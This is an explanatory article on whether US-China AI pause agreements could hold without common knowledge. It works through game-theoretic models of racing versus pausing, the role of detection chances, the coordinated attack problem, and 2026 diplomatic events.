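# Can international AI pause agreements work without true common knowledge?

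## What is common knowledge, and why might an AI pause need it?

In an AI pause agreement, states agree to stop or limit gains in frontier AI capability for a period. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Suppose each country's government would pause if it were sure the other would too. Either may still race, meaning keep advancing capability openly or in secret, because it doubts the other. Even a government that trusts its rival's intentions has reason to race if it suspects that the rival doubts it and will race out of fear.

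Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, use the term "common knowledge" for the condition that would remove all such doubts, including doubts about doubts. No government can watch everything that happens in another's data centres, so two rivals would probably have to pause without full common knowledge. Whether a pause is workable depends on how close to it they would need to get.

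### What a pause would restrict

Developers create frontier systems through training runs, using many thousands of specialised chips to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on vast amounts of data. A pause agreement would typically cap the computation a developer may use in a training run. Stricter drafts would also restrict research into methods that get more capability out of the same chips. Such a pause need not stop anyone from using existing models.

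Some pauses would run for a fixed term. Others would last until a condition is met, and the most ambitious drafts would keep the limits in place until developers can safely build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work). An open-ended pause is more demanding because each party has to conclude, year after year, that the other is still complying.

Each party to a pause makes sacrifices whether or not its rival complies. It forgoes the benefits of more capable systems, its AI companies and their investors lose money, and foreign inspectors may learn things it would rather keep secret. The United States, whose companies lead, would also give up some of that lead. A government that makes these sacrifices while its rival advances in secret may end up worse off than if it had never signed, so its decision depends on what it believes about the rival.

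### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

If a manager emails Ana and Ben separately to say that the office will close early on Friday, both know it, but neither can tell whether the other got an email. The early closing is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows it but may not know that the others do. If the manager instead announces it aloud with both of them in the room, each hears the news and sees the other hear it. Each also sees that the other can see them hearing it. The early closing is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

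Let F be a fact and let E(F) mean "everyone knows F". Mutual knowledge of F requires only E(F). Common knowledge also requires E(E(F)), E(E(E(F))), and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) stresses that mutual knowledge implies nothing about what anyone believes the others know.

Announcing something everybody already knows can change what people do, as an old puzzle retold in the encyclopedia shows. Two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on her face, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. At the first ring neither diner moves, because each sees sauce on the other's face and thinks the cook may have meant the other diner. Each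 then reasons, "If my face were clean, she would have seen no sauce, concluded that she was the messy one, and wiped her face at the first ring. She did not, so my face must be messy too." At the second ring both wipe their faces. With more messy diners, the same reasoning takes one ring for each of them.

Both diners already knew what the cook told them about the sauce, but neither knew that the other knew it. As far as each could tell, her own face was clean and the other diner saw no sauce at all. Each learned from the announcement that the other knew, and only then could either draw a conclusion from the other's sitting still. Governments face a similar problem when they try to interpret each other's restraint. A rival's inaction is informative only to a government that has some idea of what the rival knows and how it would act on that knowledge.

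### Lewis's account and Aumann's definition

An endless series of statements seems too much for any human mind to hold, so the philosopher David Lewis looked for something finite that could generate the series. His *Convention* (1969) gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, in which the source is typically a public event. The event grounds common knowledge of a fact within a group if everyone has reason to believe that the event happened, if the event gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it happened, and if the event indicates the fact to everyone. Lewis adds that the members must share standards of reasoning and have grounds for thinking that they share them.

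The manager's announcement meets these conditions. It gives Ana reason to believe that the office will close early and that Ben heard the announcement. Since she expects Ben to draw the same conclusion she did, she also has reason to believe that he expects the early closing. Ben can reconstruct Ana's reasoning, Ana can reconstruct his, and so on indefinitely. Neither has to work through the whole series, as long as the reasons for each step are available to them.

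A treaty signing is a public event in Lewis's sense. When two leaders sign a pause agreement in front of cameras, both know that the signing took place, and each knows that the other knows. This can make it common knowledge that both have promised to pause without making it common knowledge that both will. Whether the signing indicates that they will pause depends on how reliable each government considers such promises, and governments with different histories and legal systems may judge that differently.

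In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann independently developed a different definition from Lewis's, based on which situations people cannot tell apart. He listed the situations that might be the real one and, for each person, grouped together those that the person's information does not distinguish. Each step moves from one situation to another in the same group, using either person's groups. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that can be reached from the real one in any number of steps.

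The two emails do not create common knowledge by this test. Suppose the manager emails people only when the office will close early. Both emails arrived, but Ana cannot distinguish this situation from one in which only hers arrived. In that situation, Ben has no email, and he cannot distinguish it from one in which the manager emailed nobody and the office keeps its usual hours. Two steps therefore lead to a situation in which the office does not close early, so the early closing is not common knowledge, even though Ana and Ben both know about it. When the manager tells them both in the same room, no such chain can start, because there is no situation in which only one of them hears.

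Suppose that two governments take the place of Ana and Ben, that both are pausing, and that each has good intelligence about the other. Washington cannot rule out that Beijing's analysts have misread an ordinary American data centre as a sign of cheating. Analysts who had made that mistake could not rule out a secret American project. The pause is therefore not common knowledge, even though both governments may be close to certain of it. Under Aumann's definition, even a remote possibility of such a mistake is enough to prevent common knowledge. This strictness is one reason why theorists developed approximate versions for cases where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "strict common knowledge seems impossible".

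### Why a pause might need it

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If each state wants to pause when the other pauses and to race when the other races, then both pausing and both racing are Nash equilibria.

The definition does not determine which of these will happen. To predict that, Washington needs to estimate what Beijing will do. Beijing's decision depends on what it expects Washington to do, so Washington also has to estimate Beijing's expectations, and Beijing has to do the same for Washington's. Common knowledge that both will pause would answer all these questions at once, but something weaker might be enough. Washington strictly needs only enough confidence that Beijing will pause, and the deeper layers of belief matter only because they affect that confidence.

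Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, put common knowledge near the centre of their advice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two countries choosing how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In every version of the game, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too. The researchers conclude that even countries whose incentives favour cooperation will achieve it only with robust mechanisms to "share information to establish common knowledge and verify mutual commitments".

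That conclusion is plausible, but their model does not establish it. They assume complete information, meaning that both countries know the payoffs, risks and probabilities and see them the same way. Neither country doubts what its rival knows or wants, so the model cannot be used to calculate how much damage such doubts would do or how much shared confidence would be enough. Abraham and colleagues list incomplete information and differing perceptions among the topics for future work.

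The report also uses "common knowledge" for two different things. Early on, it calls for coordination mechanisms grounded in common knowledge of the global *risks* of advancing toward AGI. Later it is concerned with commitments, and with whether each country can tell that its rival is cooperating. Published research and widely reported accidents can do a lot to spread a shared view of the risks. They do much less to show one government what another is doing in its own data centres, and two governments that agreed entirely about the danger could still race because neither could see what the other was doing. However, the report's historical parallels suggest that the standard cannot be absolute. It cites nuclear arms control as a case of adversaries restraining themselves, and the governments that signed those agreements were never perfectly certain about each other.

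### Where things stood in December 2026

No pause agreement exists, and neither the United States nor China has committed to stopping or limiting gains in frontier AI capability. During 2026, however, the idea of a coordinated slowdown gained open support inside the companies that would have to carry it out, and the two governments began to talk about AI risks.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced its text with 1,224 signatures. A few days later, *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the total as 1,324. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say every company and every country is under intense pressure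 not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back work with other countries on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time, or any government to impose a pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. On the day of publication, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. These shares are small, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub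 Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

The statement was a public event of the kind Lewis described. Researchers at rival companies could see who else had signed, and knew that others could see their names. But it showed only that the signers wanted tools. It gave nobody grounds to expect that a particular competitor would hold back, and it gave the Chinese government little evidence of what the US government would do.

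Meanwhile, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of discussions on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the leaders met again in Washington in September, Chinese state media and commentators were already attributing American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and predicting tighter US controls on Chinese AI.

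The September summit produced two commitments on AI: a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents, and a dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs in the wider summit but noted that some experts still thought the steps important. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements of the AI commitments, which use almost the same words. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council of an "AI Dialogue". The difference is small, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

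On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

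Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", a phrase too vague for either side to know what the other has committed to.

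Bessent announced the most definite result the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That rule covers only military decisions, so both countries can still train models as capable as they like. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

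In early December, it was still not publicly clear what the dialogue itself, as opposed to the leaders' meeting, had produced in November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce are up for decision.

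## When would a state keep a pause if it expected its rival to keep it?

A government that is confident its rival will pause can either pause as well or use the rival's restraint to get ahead. Shared confidence helps a pause agreement only if both governments would rather pause, and that depends on how they value the possible outcomes.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Game theorists therefore call racing the "dominant" choice. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

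In the relevant kind of coordination game, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis used both descriptions of rivalry in 1978 to analyse the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure.

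Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two AI powers deciding whether to pause and gives both the same illustrative payoffs. The table shows the payoffs for one state.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **State races** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from a few assumptions. Each state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both states make the same choice. A catastrophe wipes out both values. Its probability is 10 per cent if neither state advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

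- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Race against a pausing rival: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Pause against a racing rival: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan acknowledges that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the numbers illustrate a structure and are not estimates for the United States or China.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, a state gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival races, the state gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Both states therefore race and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. Greater confidence that the rival will pause increases the incentive to race, because racing gains a state 0.7 if the rival pauses but only 0.4 if the rival races.

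### How the chance of getting caught changes the game

A state that breaks a pause would probably do so secretly. Let the detection chance, d, be the probability that its rival discovers a secret advance early enough to respond. In Gan's game, a rival that does so can resume development, and both states then race. It has good reason to resume, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from continuing to wait.

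Breaking the pause is now a gamble. The cheat gets 1.0 if the rival catches it in time and 3.2 if not. The state that kept the pause is also better off than before, since it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6 whenever it catches the cheat. Two of the four payoffs change:

- Race against a pausing rival: (1 − d) × 3.2 + d × 1.0
- Pause against a racing rival: (1 − d) × 0.6 + d × 1.0

At a detection chance of 35 per cent, the first is 0.65 × 3.2 + 0.35 × 1.0 = 2.43, and the second is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 1.0 = 0.74. At 50 per cent, they are 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 and 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. These results, and the others worked out below from Gan's payoffs, are this reference's own calculations.

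| Detection chance | Both pause | Race against a pausing rival | Pause against a racing rival | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 35% | 2.5 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.0 | Coordination game |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Coordination game |

In the last two rows, a state that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too. Pausing becomes the better choice at a detection chance of about 32 per cent, which matches Gan's figure. This is surprisingly low, since about two in three secret advances would still go undetected. It is enough because a state that cheats risks a fairly good outcome for one that is only somewhat better. Monitoring also costs money, but both states pay for it whether they comply or cheat, so it does not affect the choice between pausing and racing.

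Even when cheating can be detected, both states racing remains an equilibrium. A state that pauses while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.6 + 0.4d, where d is the chance of detection. Unless detection is certain, that is less than the 1.0 it would get by racing too. Two governments that each expect the other to cheat will therefore both cheat, even if the chance of detection is 90 per cent.

### How the danger of racing changes the game

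A state may also keep a pause because it fears the technology itself, and the greater that fear, the smaller the chance of detection needed to deter it from racing. In the example, a state that races alone faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 34 per cent and everything else stayed the same, racing against a pausing rival would be worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as pausing. A government that put the danger above 34 per cent would want to match a rival's pause even with no chance of detection. One that put it at 30 per cent would want to do so if the chance of detection were more than about 12 per cent.

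Abraham and colleagues, the RAND researchers who called for common knowledge, divide the possibilities in a similar way. In their single-round game, two countries choose between "baseline" and "accelerated" development, and one of them builds AGI first. The first country receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

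Suppose the rival chooses baseline. Choosing baseline too is worth 0.5A + 0.5B, and accelerating is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from accelerating alone:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is positive and a coordination game if it is negative. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, accelerating alone brings an advantage of 2 before the cost c. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a coordination game when c is 3.

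If the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whatever the first country does. The first country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too, which is always positive, so racing remains an equilibrium however large the danger is. This result relies on a simplifying assumption, which the researchers acknowledge, that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer added to the danger, joining a race would be less attractive.

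Both governments also have the same estimate of c. If one thought c was 3 and the other thought it was 1, the second would accelerate whatever it expected the first to do, and the first would accelerate in response if it knew this. For both pausing and racing to be equilibria, each government has to fear the danger enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for one state being ahead of the other and finds four "worlds", compared with RAND's two.

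| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, and no other outcome is stable |
| Trust | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and no other outcome is stable |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races |

In the model, a safe victory in the race to superintelligence is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case everyone loses C. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk. The model also includes technological uncertainty, which makes the better-placed state less sure of winning.

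If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the researchers plot, their formulas imply that racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Against a pausing rival, pausing is then worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe victory is. Pausing is better if C exceeds about 1.6. A state would pause even against a racing rival only if C exceeded about 8.9. Between those values, the states are in the Trust world.

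The Trust range shrinks when one state is ahead. It runs from about 2.8 to 4.3 if the leader would have a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and it disappears if that chance is 88 per cent. With a lead that large, the obstacle to a pause at moderate values of C is the follower, which sees the leader's caution as its best opportunity to catch up. It would not pause even if it were confident that the leader would. These figures come from the formulas, and nobody has measured C for any government.

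Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, polls showing public alarm, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence that governments fear losing control more than losing the race, which is the comparison the model depends on. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary was still insisting that American labs had to keep their lead.

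### When rivals can watch each other and adjust

In the models above, each state chooses once. In practice, governments and companies can speed up, slow down and respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two rivals that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In their model, a disaster that ends both rivals' profits becomes possible only if the more advanced rival goes beyond what safety research has made safe.

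In this model, "pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does, so it corresponds to an agreement that limits capability gains without stopping them. The players are companies that care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both companies slow to speed g instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much to a company as it is under the actual, changing risk.

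| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two amounts | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half speed, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. For a company with a small lead over a rival that always races, racing immediately is worth 0.3448 and holding back until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396. The company therefore races, although both companies would be better off if both paced. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth while waiting for safety research.

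The model so far assumes that each company can see how capable the other's systems are. But AI companies build and use systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between a company building a system and its rival learning of it. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and keep it. When the effective hazard is low, pacing fails however short the delay, and when it is high, pacing can survive any delay. In the middle range, provided that even the greatest hazard stays below the upper boundary, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

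With any delay, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every level of danger. If two equally advanced companies are racing and one slows down, it falls behind without making the world safer, because the danger depends on the more advanced company. Each side may therefore wait for the other to slow down, even when the danger is severe and widely recognised.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines a case where stopping is permanent and each company sees immediately when the other stops. A company can then stop first, knowing that its rival will see this and want to stop too. If it is common knowledge that both companies are rational, the technology does not pass a certain level in any equilibrium. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is again an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster.

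### The case that racing is always better

Many sceptics believe the situation is a prisoner's dilemma and will remain one. If they are right, building shared confidence between governments is a waste of effort.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round game in which the United States and China both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Expecting to lose from AGI may not prevent a race either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value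 for them.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two well-known versions of the argument to rebut them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because a state could too easily break out and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas those who fear AI most think that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of an AI catastrophe was "well north of 50%".

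*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* gives a more complete argument in four steps, the first of which concerns repetition. According to the Folk Theorem, a standard result about repeated games, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it. The essay argues that this cannot work for superintelligence because the first state to cross some capability threshold wins permanently. Each state can choose to end the game, and would gain much more by doing so than by continuing to cooperate.

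The second step is that nobody can verify compliance. Some research programmes would look exactly like safety research or ordinary narrow AI until they crossed the threshold. Secret nuclear programmes leak evidence, so suspicion can build over time, but according to the essay, AI programmes leak almost no evidence.

The third step concerns choosing when the probabilities are unknown. "Regret" is the difference between what a player received and what its best choice would have given it. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* recommends the choice whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If a state pauses, its rival may win permanent supremacy, which the essay values at an astronomically large amount. A state that cheats risks only sanctions or military strikes, so cheating has the smaller maximum regret.

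In the last step of the argument, uncertainty alone becomes a reason to race. To keep the pause, a government would need to be nearly certain that its rival was not cheating, and it can never be that certain. Each government knows that the others reason the same way, so they grow more suspicious over time that somebody has already started, and all of them conclude that they should race now.

### Replies to the sceptics

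The most direct reply to these arguments is that they omit or undercount the harm a reckless winner does to itself. The security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* depends only on capability, so racing wins by assumption. Root finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how much risk is needed. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, let losing be as bad as winning is good, and let D be the harm if the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. If q is the probability that the winner loses control, a side that builds while the other pauses expects:

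(1 − q)W − qD

Pausing is better when this is below 0, which happens when q is greater than W / (W + D). If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, so Ash's figure is right in that case. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, because a side that expects its rival to build still prefers to build.

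The harm from losing the race and living under a rival's superintelligence does not affect the threshold, so however great it is, it cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But a greater harm makes a state worse off if it pauses while its rival races, which makes it harder for the state to trust its rival.

The threshold depends heavily on what leaders want. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to greatly extend their own life, which would make winning much more valuable and raise the threshold. According to the essay, if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, both sides may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when q is low.

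A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* made the same basic objection, that AI systems might be the only winners, so a state that cheats would lose too. The sceptic agreed that this makes the prize a gamble, but said verification would be just as hard, because nobody can tell whether a pausing rival is using its computing power for safety research or for a secret advance. The sceptic also worried that a pause would favour reckless cheats, since the people least concerned about safety would be the most willing to break it. This is a strong point, because a shared danger deters only those who believe in it.

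The claim that cooperation needs an endless game is weaker. In the coordination games above, pausing is the best response to a pause even if the states meet only once. Repetition can also help when the game may end at any time. Abraham and colleagues study a version in which AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − p and ends the game. Cooperation can last if p is high enough and both countries get higher payoffs before AGI arrives from joint caution than from joint acceleration. A sceptic would reply that a cheating state chooses when the game ends, whereas p is fixed in this model. Gan's game comes closer to meeting that objection. In it, an advance that the rival fails to detect is decisive, but a moderate chance of detection still makes pausing worthwhile.

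The main remaining disagreement is about verification. The essay requires near certainty that a rival is complying, while in the running example a detection chance of only 32 per cent is enough. If secret AI work leaves almost no evidence, even 32 per cent is unachievable. The commenter suggested restricting advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are much easier to observe than software. The sceptic agreed that this would be stronger, but objected that the danger depends on capability, and that a breakthrough in methods could produce dangerous capability with little computing power. How far physical restrictions can limit capability is an empirical question that cannot be settled by game theory.

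To test the argument from regret on the running example, suppose a government knows nothing about the chance of detection, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If it pauses, its greatest regret is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, when its rival pauses and would never have caught it cheating. If it races, its greatest regret is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, when its rival pauses and is certain to catch it. Pausing has the smaller maximum regret, so the government should pause under the sceptic's rule. It should race under that rule if an undetected breakout were worth more than 4.0, or if suffering one were bad enough. Uncertainty alone therefore does not favour racing. The essay's conclusion comes from its assumption that the prize for winning is larger than every other stake, including the harm the winner's own AI might do.

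### Where common knowledge matters

If either pausing or racing is dominant, a government will choose it whatever it expects its rival to do, so assurances about the rival cannot sustain a pause when racing is dominant. When both pausing and racing are equilibria, doubts about the rival, including doubts about the rival's doubts, can decide the outcome. In the running example, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, the two governments could end up with 2.5 each or 1.0 each, and the payoffs alone do not determine which.

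In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, he answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer that. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both executives were talking about competing companies, and neither government has said anything equivalent.

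The size of the possible gains and losses also matters. If the chance of detection is 35 per cent, a state that pauses instead of racing gains only 0.07 if its rival also pauses, and loses 0.26 if its rival races. At 50 per cent, it gains 0.4 and loses 0.2 in the same two cases. Both are coordination games, but a government would need to be much surer that its rival will pause when the chance of detection is 35 per cent than when it is 50.

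## Why can messages between rivals not produce common knowledge?

If any message can get lost, two governments cannot create common knowledge that both will pause, no matter how many confirmations they exchange. One can tell the other that it will pause, the other can confirm, and the first can confirm that it received the confirmation, but some doubt remains. Even when each government would keep the pause if it were sure the other would too, this doubt can do harm, and how much depends on the payoffs.

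### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost in the dark or be captured. The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced this puzzle in 1978, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains it in terms of what the generals know.

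Suppose General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and B receives it. A does not know that B received it, so B sends an acknowledgement. A receives the acknowledgement, but B does not know this, and B knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore needs A to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

No finite exchange of messages is enough. Suppose the generals have a plan that guarantees that they attack together or not at all, and that some smallest number of delivered messages leads them to attack. This number can't be zero, because B would never hear of the attack. The general who sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so that general would attack even if it were lost. The plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, so the other general must attack without receiving it. Both would then attack with one fewer message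 delivered, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

Each delivered message adds at most one layer of knowledge about the plan, but a guaranteed joint attack requires every layer. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if a channel can fail at any moment, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. This holds even if every message arrives.

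No plan can even guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will *eventually* follow. Making a joint attack very likely is much easier. If A sends three messengers by separate routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of capture, and then attacks regardless, B hears of the plan 99.9 per cent of the time. A has to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking alone, a risk the generals in the puzzle refuse to take.

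Governments have better ways to communicate than the generals' messenger, and a public signing can make their promises common knowledge, though not their compliance. Each government monitors the other's compliance through satellites, inspectors and spies, all of which can miss violations, and the other government cannot be sure what this monitoring has found. The governments therefore face the generals' problem when they try to make it common knowledge that both are complying.

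### Uncertain delivery times

Two rivals can fail to reach common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose Washington sends Beijing a message at noon, without writing the time on it, and both know that delivery takes either no time or exactly one hour. At 1 p.m. Washington knows that Beijing has the message. Beijing cannot tell whether delivery took no time or an hour, so it has to wait an hour after receiving the message to be sure that Washington knows it has arrived. Beijing may have received the message as late as 1 p.m., so Washington has to wait until 2 p.m. to be sure that Beijing knows that Washington knows. Each further layer of knowledge takes another hour, and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so the two never reach it.

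The delay itself does not prevent common knowledge. If delivery always took exactly an hour, the message sent at noon would be common knowledge at 1 p.m. The same would be true if Washington had written "sent at noon" on it and both governments used the same clock.

Halpern and Moses argue that practically every real system has some uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge in such a system. Even people in the same room may not all take in an announcement at the same instant. By that standard, the manager who told Ana and Ben about the early closing did not create common knowledge either. Halpern and Moses still think it is often safe to treat announcements as common knowledge, because nothing the people involved go on to experience will contradict that assumption.

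They also define weaker states that real systems can reach. Each keeps the layered structure of common knowledge but doesn't require everyone to learn the fact at the same instant.

| State | When each party knows the fact and knows that this state holds | Channel that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-common knowledge | Within the same period of length epsilon | Every message arrives, and all parties receive it within epsilon of each other |
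| Eventual common knowledge | At some time | Every message arrives, but there is no limit on the delay |
| Timestamped common knowledge | At an agreed time on the party's own clock | Every message arrives before that time on every clock |

Epsilon-common knowledge is enough for actions that have to happen within a time epsilon of each other. A pause is that kind of action, since a government gains little by stopping a few days after its rival. A treaty that names a starting date relies on timestamped common knowledge. Eventual common knowledge would be a poor basis for a pause, because a rival that is certain to stop, but at an unknown date, might gain a decisive lead first.

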